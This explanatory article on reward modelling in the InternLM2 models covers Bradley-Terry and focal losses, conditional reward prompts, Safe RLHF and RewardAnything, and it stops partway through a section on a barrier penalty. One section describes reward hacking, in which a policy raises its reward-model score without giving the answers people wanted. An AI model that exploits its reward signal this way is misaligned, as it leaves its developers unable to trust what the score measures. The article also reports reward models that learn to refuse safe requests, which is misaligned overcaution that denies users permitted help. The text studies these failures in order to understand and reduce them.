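# Reward modelling and conditional online RLHF in the InternLM models

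## What is a reward model, and which problems did InternLM2 set out to solve?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single training run may need a couple of hundred thousand scores, which would be impractical to collect from people.

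Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops the InternLM language models, published three linked pieces of work on reward models between March 2024 and July 2025. All three bear on the open question of how far a reward model can be trusted on tasks and language models that were absent from its training data.

### The RLHF pipeline

InternLM2, the laboratory's 2024 model family, follows a training method from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained language model to reproduce example answers written by contractors. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions; here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution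 over answers to a prompt.

Next comes the reward model. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every two answers in a ranking make a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, in which the developers swap the final layer, the part that predicts the next word, for one that outputs a single number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry loss, after a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

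P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose that A gets a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the reward model predicts that a person will choose A with probability σ(1.5), or about 0.82. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training changes the two scores only a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's about four and a half times as strongly. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Since the scale has no natural zero, OpenAI shifted it so that the contractors' own example answers scored 0 on average.

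OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. To see whether a reward model also predicts the preferences of new people, the researchers split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, was 69.6 per cent for the held-out group and 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training. That is a small loss, but the experiment did not test the reward model on unfamiliar tasks or policies.

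The last step is reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. A further network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes answers that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far any one update can move the policy. The quantity to maximise is not the bare reward but

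r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ),

where π is the policy in training and π_SFT the policy it started from. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far training has moved the policy, and the whole term goes by the name of KL penalty. Meta, in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open chat models, set β to 0.01 for the smaller ones. At that setting an answer that training has made ten times as likely forfeits 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023, of its reward.

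In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe running four models of equal size together in this step: the policy, the critic, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty, and the reward model. They identified two problems with the existing method, concerning the limits of what a single reward can express and what happens when a policy is optimized hard against it.

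### Conflicting preferences

People want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but ranking answers by helpfulness can give the opposite order from ranking them by harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers had already reported this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for which they collected separate preference data on each quality. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies fully and is well organized. The second answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

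A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot rank the same two answers in both orders. If the labels for such a pair are evenly split, the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. If 70 per cent of the labels favour the compliant answer, the loss is smallest when that answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The reward then reflects the mixture of labels in the data set and does not measure either quality on its own.

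Meta responded by training two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During PPO, it used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially risky or the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model reached an accuracy of 63.2 per cent and the safety model 56.2. On the safety test set, the safety model was only slightly ahead, with 64.5 per cent to the helpfulness model's 62.8. Meta tentatively attributed this pattern to tension between the two aims. The comparison is imperfect because the helpfulness model's training mixture included a good deal of safety data, while helpfulness data made up only a tenth of the safety model's.

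Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) later isolated the effect better in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some on the helpfulness part, some on the harmlessness part and some on both. The harmlessness models learned to favour refusals. They were right 98.7 per cent of the time on a test of requests that deserve refusal, but only 5.8 per cent of the time on a companion test of requests that merely sound dangerous and should be answered. The models trained on both parts did not combine the strengths of the specialists trained on one. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got right only 57 per cent on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks. All the models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and were far smaller than those laboratories use in practice, so the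 size of the loss may not carry over. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, found the trade-off among stronger models too. Those near the top for helpfulness tended to rank lower for harmlessness, and vice versa.

Cai and colleagues objected to Meta's arrangement because each additional reward model takes up computing power and slows training, not because the rewards were bad. Training already involved running four models of equal size, so a second reward model would make five. They also had more than two preferences to reconcile, including helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy in multi-step reasoning. They therefore used a single reward model and gave it a conditional system prompt, an instruction specifying which kind of preference to apply.

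### Reward hacking

The other problem is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without giving the answers people wanted. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and will overrate some answers. PPO trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers, so it reinforces the overrated answers along with the good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked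 both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first, peaked and then fell.

Simple formulas describe the gold curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning the gold reward follows

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

and for best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, it follows R(d) = d (α − βd). Here α governs the early gains and β, which has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty, governs how quickly the proxy's errors eat them up. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. The best-of-n formula passed a real test: the researchers chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both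 gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

Two findings from Gao and colleagues matter for InternLM2 in particular. First, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage a faulty reward model can do but does not fix the reward model. Second, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Cai and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that hacking is a problem especially as policies grow more powerful, but this comparison does not support the claim, though two sizes are too few to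 settle the matter.

The experiment dates from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation, but its basic pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how the amount of data matters, which the 2022 paper had left vague. In their theory, the best attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer who lets the policy drift further than log M gains nothing more and risks a worse result. They varied M from 600 to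 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, and the predicted curve fitted the peak gold reward closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy).

Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons add little. Ignoring constants, five hundred times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. But the theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, where earlier results guide the choice of new pairs, to future work. They also did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

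Adaptive collection of preference data was already common practice in 2023. Meta gathered new comparisons every week from its latest chat models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. InternLM2 took a similar approach. Cai and colleagues ran PPO in three rounds and repaired the reward model between rounds, partly with small sets of preference pairs targeting newly discovered exploits. They called this loop, combined with the conditional reward model, Conditional Online RLHF, or COOL RLHF.

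### The InternLM reward work

InternLM is a series of openly released language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built InternLM2 together with SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. InternLM2 came in sizes of 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, and the laboratory released its chat models from both before and after RLHF, so that outsiders could examine what the reinforcement learning had changed. In their 2025 survey of the field, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, class its conditional reward model among the sequence classifiers, the ordinary kind that reads one answer and outputs one score. Its architecture is conventional, then, and the novelty lies in what it reads alongside the answer and in how the developers keep it up to date. The reward work has three stages:

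- March 2024: the InternLM2 report presents COOL RLHF. It addresses the expense of running several reward models and the tendency of a fixed one to invite hacking.
- Mid-2024: the laboratory releases the InternLM2-Reward models. Chat models give only indirect evidence about the reward model that helped to train them; a reward model released in its own right allows outsiders to measure its preference accuracy directly.
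- July 2025: Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, present POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning. It goes after the dependence on human preference labels, which the earlier reward models shared, by first training a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same policy.

In the POLAR paper, Dou and colleagues criticize preference labels more broadly than either complaint in the InternLM2 report. They argue that annotators apply different standards, that large sets of good labels are slow and costly to collect, and that the resulting reward models often do badly outside the range of their training data. Several of them had also worked on InternLM2, whose reward model was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. The peer-reviewed paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading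 machine-learning conference.

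## How can one reward model serve conflicting preferences?

The conditional system prompt relies on the ability to follow instructions, which InternLM2's reward model inherited from the SFT model it started from. Cai and colleagues expected that a model that could already follow many kinds of instruction would also follow instructions about how to judge an answer. SALMON, a 2023 paper, had already used a reward model that took explicit instructions. Yu, Zeng and colleagues point out in *RewardAnything* (2025) that SALMON's developers released neither that reward model nor its training data.

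### How the prompts work

Write k for the conditional system prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula keeps its shape, but the reward now depends on k:

P(A preferred to B, given k) = σ(r(k, x, A) − r(k, x, B)).

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. Answer A explains how, and answer B declines. Of the annotators judging helpfulness, 80 per cent choose A, while 80 per cent of those judging harmlessness choose B. If the data set has equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, a reward model without a system prompt that specifies the standard minimises its loss by giving both answers the same reward. Its average loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69. With the system prompt, the model can score A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for helpfulness, and lower by the same amount for harmlessness. This reduces the average loss to about 0.50, and the remaining loss comes from disagreement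 among annotators applying the same standard.

During training, the reward model receives different prompts for different kinds of data, which include dialogue, article writing, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. During PPO, the policy receives a query and writes an answer. The training system then puts the prompt for the query's domain before the query and answer, and the reward model scores the combined text.

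The policy, the critic and the frozen copy of the starting policy never receive the prompt. The policy therefore has to learn from the query alone what kind of answer will score well, as it must after release, when nobody supplies such a prompt. The critic has to predict the score without the prompt, which helps determine it. If two nearly identical queries carried different prompts, neither model could account for the difference in reward, and the policy would probably learn a compromise.

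Using one reward model for conflicting preferences takes very little extra computing power. The reward model processes slightly more text, and the PPO stage still uses four models.

Cai and colleagues describe what the conditional prompts do but do not print them; their appendix reproduces only the prompts used to evaluate the chat models. The released materials do not supply the wording either. The team trained the released reward models with XTuner, an open-source toolkit. XTuner's guide to preference data, *偏好数据集*, allows a system message in each training example, but its sample shows only the generic "You are a helpful assistant." The toolkit's introduction to reward models, *Reward Model 介绍*, promotes InternLM2's loss function but does not mention conditional prompts. On its model card for the 7-billion-parameter reward model, InternLM notes that it left the prompts out when testing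 on RewardBench, to keep the comparison with other models fair. The card's sample code for best-of-n sampling gives the same generic message to the language model and the reward model, whereas in PPO only the reward model received an instruction of this kind. Anyone can download the reward model and get scores from it, but these documents do not give people outside the laboratory enough information to reproduce its conditional use.

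Cai and colleagues also do not explain how they assigned queries to domains, writing only that queries from different domains receive "appropriate" prompts. If they drew the queries from collections with known topics, they could have assigned each query by its source. Otherwise, they would have needed a classifier or human sorters.

This omission matters more than the missing wording, because assigning a domain settles conflicts between preferences. If a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, annotators judging helpfulness might prefer an answer with a specific figure, while annotators judging harmlessness might prefer one that sends the parent to a doctor. The reward model can represent both rankings, but the assigned prompt determines which one PPO uses. The people who sort the queries and write the prompts therefore decide which preference wins, without stating how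 to weigh one against the other.

### What the ablation measures

To test the prompts, Cai and colleagues compared the preference accuracy of 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on mixed data, with and without the prompts, on six public test sets. Three come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The other three contain summaries compared by OpenAI's annotators, Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences data set (SHP), and solutions to mathematics problems from OpenAI's PRM800K. The comparison also includes two reward models from 2023, UltraRM-13B and Alibaba's Qwen reward model.

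| Test set | UltraRM-13B | QwenRM | InternLM2 7B without prompts | InternLM2 7B with prompts | Gain from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-base | 75.02 | 73.98 | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic helpful-online | 65.34 | 64.57 | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic harmless-base | 37.02 | not reported | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI summaries | 74.48 | 69.99 | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
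| Stanford SHP | 74.36 | 60.10 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| PRM800K | 48.77 | 70.52 | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

The prompts helped on all six test sets. Adding them moved the InternLM2 model from trailing UltraRM on four sets to leading on all six, though its lead on helpful-base was less than a tenth of a point.

UltraRM's results show the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. It picked the preferred answer in 75.02 per cent of the helpful-base pairs but in only 37.02 per cent of the harmless-base pairs, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A plausible explanation is that UltraRM had learned to favour full and compliant answers, which annotators often reject when they judge harmlessness.

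Yet the InternLM2 model without prompts did not have this problem. It scored 73.26 on helpful-base and 72.48 on harmless-base, so training on mixed data was enough to make it competent at both. This was possible because its input still included the query. Anthropic gathered its harmlessness data by asking people to provoke a language model into harmful answers, and its helpfulness data by asking them to seek help with ordinary tasks. A reward model can learn to favour caution when a query looks like a provocation and thoroughness when it looks like a task. Data collected this way may rarely contain the strict form of the conflict, in which the same two answers receive opposite labels.

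That leaves little room for the prompt to help. The gain on harmlessness, 0.71 points, is the smallest of the six and may be due to chance. Cai and colleagues don't report margins of error or the number of pairs in each test. If there were 2,000 pairs and the two reward models ranked a tenth of them differently, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, as large as the gain.

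The evidence is much better for the summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics, where the prompts removed between 18 and 22 per cent of the errors, compared with less than 3 per cent on harmless-base. The reason for the larger gains is unclear. A request for advice on Reddit can look just like a request to a chatbot, but the labels in SHP come from Reddit users' votes rather than paid annotators, so it may not be possible to tell from the query alone which standard applies. This explanation fits mathematics less well, because mathematics is easy to recognise. There the prompt may have made the separation easier to learn in a single pass through the data.

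On either account, the prompt could be working as a label for where the data came from. It would then help with the kinds of preference the reward model was trained on, but little with new ones. Cai and colleagues did not report results with an unfamiliar prompt, or with the wrong prompt for a query, so the ablation does not show whether the reward model follows instructions or has memorised a few labels.

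The experiment also does not directly test conflicting preferences. A direct test would show the reward model the same two answers under a helpfulness prompt and a harmlessness prompt, and check whether its ranking reverses when the annotators' ranking does. It would also be useful to compare the conditional model with separate reward models trained on the same data. Cai and colleagues write that their design manages contradictory preferences "without sacrificing accuracy", but comparisons with UltraRM and QwenRM cannot establish this because those models were trained on different data. Results on harmless-base also do not show whether a reward model penalizes answers to innocent questions that sound dangerous, as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness specialists did.

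The ablation supports keeping different domains apart within one reward model, but it provides little evidence about how to resolve a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in a single answer.

### An explicit limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* approaches that dispute differently, by keeping the two preferences in separate models and setting a limit on one of them. Its annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and they also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learns from the helpfulness labels. A cost model learns from the other two kinds of label, with a loss that *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives as

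−log σ(c(riskier) − c(safer)) − log σ(s₁ c(riskier)) − log σ(s₂ c(safer)).

Here c is the cost of an answer, and s₁ and s₂ are 1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, which pushes the cost of the riskier answer above that of the safer one. The remaining terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If an answer has a cost of 2, its term adds only 0.13 to the loss when the answer is marked unsafe, but 2.13 when it is marked safe. Zero therefore marks the border between safe and unsafe. A developer needs a fixed point like this to sensibly state a limit, and an ordinary reward model doesn't have one.

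The training algorithm maximises the average reward on condition that the average cost stays at or below a threshold d, which the developer sets in advance. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out the resulting objective, to which the method adds a KL penalty, as the average over the policy's answers of

r(x, y) − λ (c(x, y) − d).

The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness reward a response loses for each unit of harm, which is measured as cost. It rises while the average cost exceeds the threshold d and falls while the average cost is below it. Suppose that d is 0, that a compliant answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, and that a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.2 the compliant answer scores 1.7 and the refusal 0.7. At λ = 1 the compliant answer scores 0.5 and the refusal 1.5. The scores are equal at λ = 0.6. A developer who fixed λ beforehand would have to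 guess the right value, and *Safe RLHF* argues that a fixed ratio risks overemphasising either helpfulness or harmlessness. With an adjustable λ, the developer specifies the acceptable level of harm and the algorithm sets λ.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, reports an early trial of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. After training, the model's answers had lower cost scores on prompts designed to elicit harm and higher reward scores on users' prompts. The helpfulness reward also showed no significant correlation with whether people had marked an answer as safe, which suggests that the labels did separate the two qualities. But a reward model and a cost model, not people, scored the answers before and after training. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments showed that such scores can improve while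 true quality declines, so this trial is weak evidence that people would have preferred the later answers.

Unlike InternLM2's design, Safe RLHF needs a cost model in addition to the four models of ordinary PPO, as well as extra labels from annotators. But it makes the trade-off visible, since anyone who knows d can tell how much average harm, as measured by the cost model, the developer was willing to accept.

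A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give some seriously harmful answers. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 4, the average is −0.5, which satisfies a threshold of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes the related criticism that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained policy is to meet its constraint, and replaces the ordinary constraint with one that must hold with high probability. RAD, a 2026 method from the same lead author, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. This could let whoever runs the model choose the balance, which Safe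 RLHF fixes during training.

The two designs are compatible in principle. A developer could score each answer twice with a conditional reward model, once under a helpfulness prompt and once under a harmlessness prompt, and set a limit on the second score. This would take more computing time but no additional model. It would work only if both scores were reliable for the same answer, which the InternLM2 ablation did not test.

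### Principles in place of fixed prompts

The prompts that instruct InternLM2's reward model correspond to kinds of preference in its training data. Yu and colleagues later wanted a reward model that could apply a standard it had not been trained on, such as a preference for concise answers without jargon, from a written description alone.

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 such principles, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four large language models acted as judges, scoring and ranking answers by how well they followed a given principle, and an algorithm extracted the parts of the ranking that most judges agreed on. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. RewardAnything, built on the open model Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a query and several answers, then writes its reasoning, a score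 for each answer and a ranking. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding evaluations close to the judges' consensus.

The RewardAnything paper tests its model on a new benchmark, RABench, which combines the 50 unseen principles with prompts from RewardBench. Two people checked each consensus ranking, and only the 1,002 that both accepted were kept. RewardAnything had a preference accuracy of 81.9 per cent, compared with 71.3 for Qwen3-8B before the extra training and 82.5 for the far more expensive GPT-4.1. Three conventional reward models scored between 63.0 and 71.4. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of the four judges whose consensus supplied the correct answers, and RewardAnything had learned from the same judges. The human check reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people approved or rejected the judges' rankings instead of making their own.

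Yu and colleagues also ran an ablation similar to InternLM2's. When they removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell by 14.5 points, to 67.4 per cent. The drop is more than twice the average gain from InternLM2's prompts on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics, but RABench is a different kind of test. It is built so that the right ranking depends on the principle, so a reward model that isn't given the principle is bound to do badly. RABench is still the better test of whether a reward model follows instructions, and its principles were new to the model.

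The training method mattered as much as the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples lowered accuracy to 62.3 per cent, below that of the untrained Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. InternLM2's reward model was also trained by a supervised method, but it learned to fit preference pairs rather than imitate written evaluations, so the result is at most a reason for caution about how well its prompts would generalise.

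A written principle can correct a known bias in reward models. In the hard setting of RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, reward models must choose between a correct, concise answer and an incorrect one that is longer and better formatted. Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything and the competing models a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. RewardAnything scored 84.4 per cent. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong conventional reward model, scored 52.6, close to chance, even with the principle in its system prompt, which is of little use to a reward model that has not learned to follow one. Much of RewardAnything's performance comes from its underlying language model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 74.4 without any reward training. On the safety part of RM-Bench, Skywork scored 96.0 and RewardAnything 90.2, so the model with fixed safety preferences did better on a quality that the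 principle did not put first.

The most relevant experiment for conflicting preferences used a single principle with several ranked goals: refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and when refusing, be gentle and offer an alternative. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF project's data, without its preference labels, using RewardAnything as the only source of reward. For comparison, they trained another copy with Skywork's reward model. The policy trained on the principle wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than either the original or the Skywork version, still refused most unsafe ones, and offered alternatives more often when it refused. It also won on general writing quality, though the judge was again GPT-4.1. The experiment covers only one principle and one small policy, but unlike InternLM2's ablation, it tests whether an instruction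 can balance competing aims within the same answer.

RewardAnything saves the expense of collecting new preference data for every new standard, but higher computing costs offset part of that saving. It writes out its reasoning before it scores, whereas InternLM2's reward model reads the answer and outputs a number. Without that reasoning, RewardAnything's accuracy on RABench drops to 73.9 per cent. Ranking several answers at once reduces the computation per answer, but RewardAnything still has to generate text at every step of a training run.

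It also lets whoever writes the principle decide the trade-off, in a form that others can read and dispute. The wording then matters a lot. Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked best. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles a model generated for itself barely improved its judgments. When the researchers kept only model-written principles that had led to correct judgments, accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions was 1.9 points higher than with self-generated principles for one model and 4.0 points higher for another. They needed the correct labels to make that selection, so the result indicates how much a good principle can help but doesn't provide a way to find one.

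Letting the reward model generate its own principles also means that people no longer choose the criteria. Yu and colleagues object that two incompatible rankings of the same answers can both be reasonable, depending on what someone wants, and that a model selecting its own criteria has no way to determine which ranking fits. *AdaPRA* (2026), a method for judging the work of data-science agents over many steps, takes its rubrics as input, as RewardAnything takes its principles, but the judging model may revise them as it goes.

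## How was InternLM2's reward model trained?

Cai and colleagues trained the reward model in a single pass over up to 2.4 million preference pairs. They modified the Bradley-Terry loss by reducing the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly and adding a penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5.

### The data

The pairs cover the domains that the conditional prompts distinguish, including dialogue, poetry, code and mathematics. According to InternLM's model card for the 20-billion-parameter reward model, the data are in English and Chinese and include both human-annotated and "AI-synthesized" pairs. "AI-synthesized" could mean that a language model wrote the answers, chose between them, or both. Neither document gives the share of each kind, the number of pairs in each domain, or how often annotators agreed.

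The missing split matters because annotators' mistakes are partly random, while an automatic judge tends to repeat the same error. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Skywork-Reward* when they sorted synthetic pairs by an existing reward model's scores. The reward model often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected the reward model was biased and lowered the scores of the smaller model's answers by hand.

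Their results also show that the number of pairs in a data set is a poor predictor of its value. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of preference accuracy in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-27B averaged 88.1 per cent after training on a public collection of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on a different collection of 378,000, and 93.8 on about 80,000 pairs selected from those 378,000. Some of the 80,000 pairs shared prompts with the benchmark, but removing the main source of overlap raised the score to 94.3.

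### From language model to scorer

Cai and colleagues built the reward model from the SFT model in the usual way, with a randomly initialised output layer that returns a single number.

A language model of this type produces an output at every token, using only the text up to that point. Cai and colleagues therefore add a special token after the answer and take the score from its output, which can draw on the whole prompt and answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a similar standard recipe, which takes the score from the final token, usually the ordinary end-of-sequence marker, and discards the other outputs.

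| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW, weight decay 0.01 |
| Learning rate | from 0.00001 down to 0.000005, on a cosine schedule |
| Passes through the data | 1 |
| Batch size | 16,384 tokens |
| Maximum context | 8,192 tokens |
| Focal exponent γ | 2 |
| Penalty weight λ | 0.02 |

The single pass was a precaution against overfitting. Liu and colleagues, with far fewer pairs, made two passes at a lower learning rate.

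Fixing the batch size in tokens saves computation, because batches with a fixed number of pairs would need padding to fill out the shorter answers. A batch of 16,384 tokens holds about 20 pairs if each prompt and answer together take 400 tokens, but only one pair if both texts reach the maximum length. If the training code averages the loss over the pairs in a batch, a pair of long answers counts for more than a pair of short ones, because it shares its batch with fewer others. Cai and colleagues do not say how they average the loss.

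### The focal ranking loss

Most preference data contain many pairs that a reward model soon learns to rank, such as a sensible answer and a garbled one. The plain loss on each is small, but there are a lot of them, and it goes on falling as the gap in reward widens. Cai and colleagues wanted to stop the model from overfitting to these easy pairs. They adapted focal loss, a 2017 method from computer vision, to get the focal ranking loss:

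−(1 − 2 max(0, P − ½))^γ log P.

P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice, σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss multiplies the plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log P, by a weight. When the model ranks the pair wrongly, P is below ½, so the maximum term is 0 and the weight is 1. As P rises above ½, the weight falls, reaching 0 at P = 1. The exponent γ controls how fast it falls.

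Training responds to the slope of the loss. The last two columns of the table give the pull on the scores, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap between them increases. For the plain loss, the pull is 1 − P. For the focal loss with γ = 2, the pull is the same up to P = ½, and above that it is 4(1 − P)² (1 − P − 2P ln P).

| P | Weight | Plain loss | Focal loss | Plain pull | Focal pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
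| 0.3 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

The focal loss removes almost all of a pair's influence at P = 0.9. In a hypothetical data set with a million pairs at P = 0.9 and 100,000 at P = 0.3, the easy pairs have a combined influence of 100,000 under the plain loss, against 70,000 for the hard ones. Under the focal loss, the easy pairs' total drops to about 12,000, far below that of the hard pairs.

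In the row for 0.6, the focal loss is smaller than the plain loss, but its pull is stronger. Widening the gap lowers both −log P and the weight in front of it, so the focal loss falls faster. Its pull is stronger from P = ½ up to about 0.69. The formula therefore discounts easy pairs and also pushes the reward model away from near-ties, which is mainly how Liu and colleagues describe it.

### What happens when labels are wrong

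A reward model cannot distinguish a difficult pair from a mislabelled one. If it has learned that A is better but the label favours B, P is low and the pair keeps its full weight. The focal loss also reduces the weight of the correctly labelled pairs that would have counteracted the error.

Suppose one label in ten is wrong among otherwise similar pairs. The plain loss is smallest when the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, because nine correct labels with a pull of 0.1 each then balance one wrong label with a pull of 0.9. Under the focal loss, the nine correct labels have a combined pull of only 0.10 at 0.9, so the wrong label draws the two scores together until the probability falls to about 0.80. The better answer still ranks higher, but the gap in reward shrinks from 2.20 to 1.39, which is less than the labels warrant.

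Evenly split labels cause a different problem. The plain loss gives both answers the same reward, which fairly reflects the disagreement. The focal loss is smallest when one of the answers has a probability of about 0.61, so training pushes the reward model to choose a favorite arbitrarily. Conditional prompts remove only the splits that come from annotators applying different standards.

Such errors are probably common. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, the rate one would expect if each departed from the majority view on about one pair in six. Cai and colleagues report no agreement rate, so we cannot work out how much the focal loss harmed their model. Training on the data only once helps, since the model has less opportunity to memorise individual mistakes.

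Other developers have handled doubtful pairs more cautiously. Liu and colleagues found that adding a set of adversarial safety pairs reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety. Keeping only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy. This is nearly the opposite of focal weighting, though they give no figures for the comparison. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), on a reward model for images and text, left out pairs in which the two answers were about equally good. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses a focal loss but also weights each pair by the square root of the strength of the preference, so slight preferences count less than clear ones. InternLM2's pairs were "binarized", with one answer marked as better, and its loss has no term for how much better.

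### The barrier penalty

Like the plain loss, the focal loss leaves all the scores free to shift up or down together. To fix the scale, Cai and colleagues add a penalty on each score x,

−(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)),

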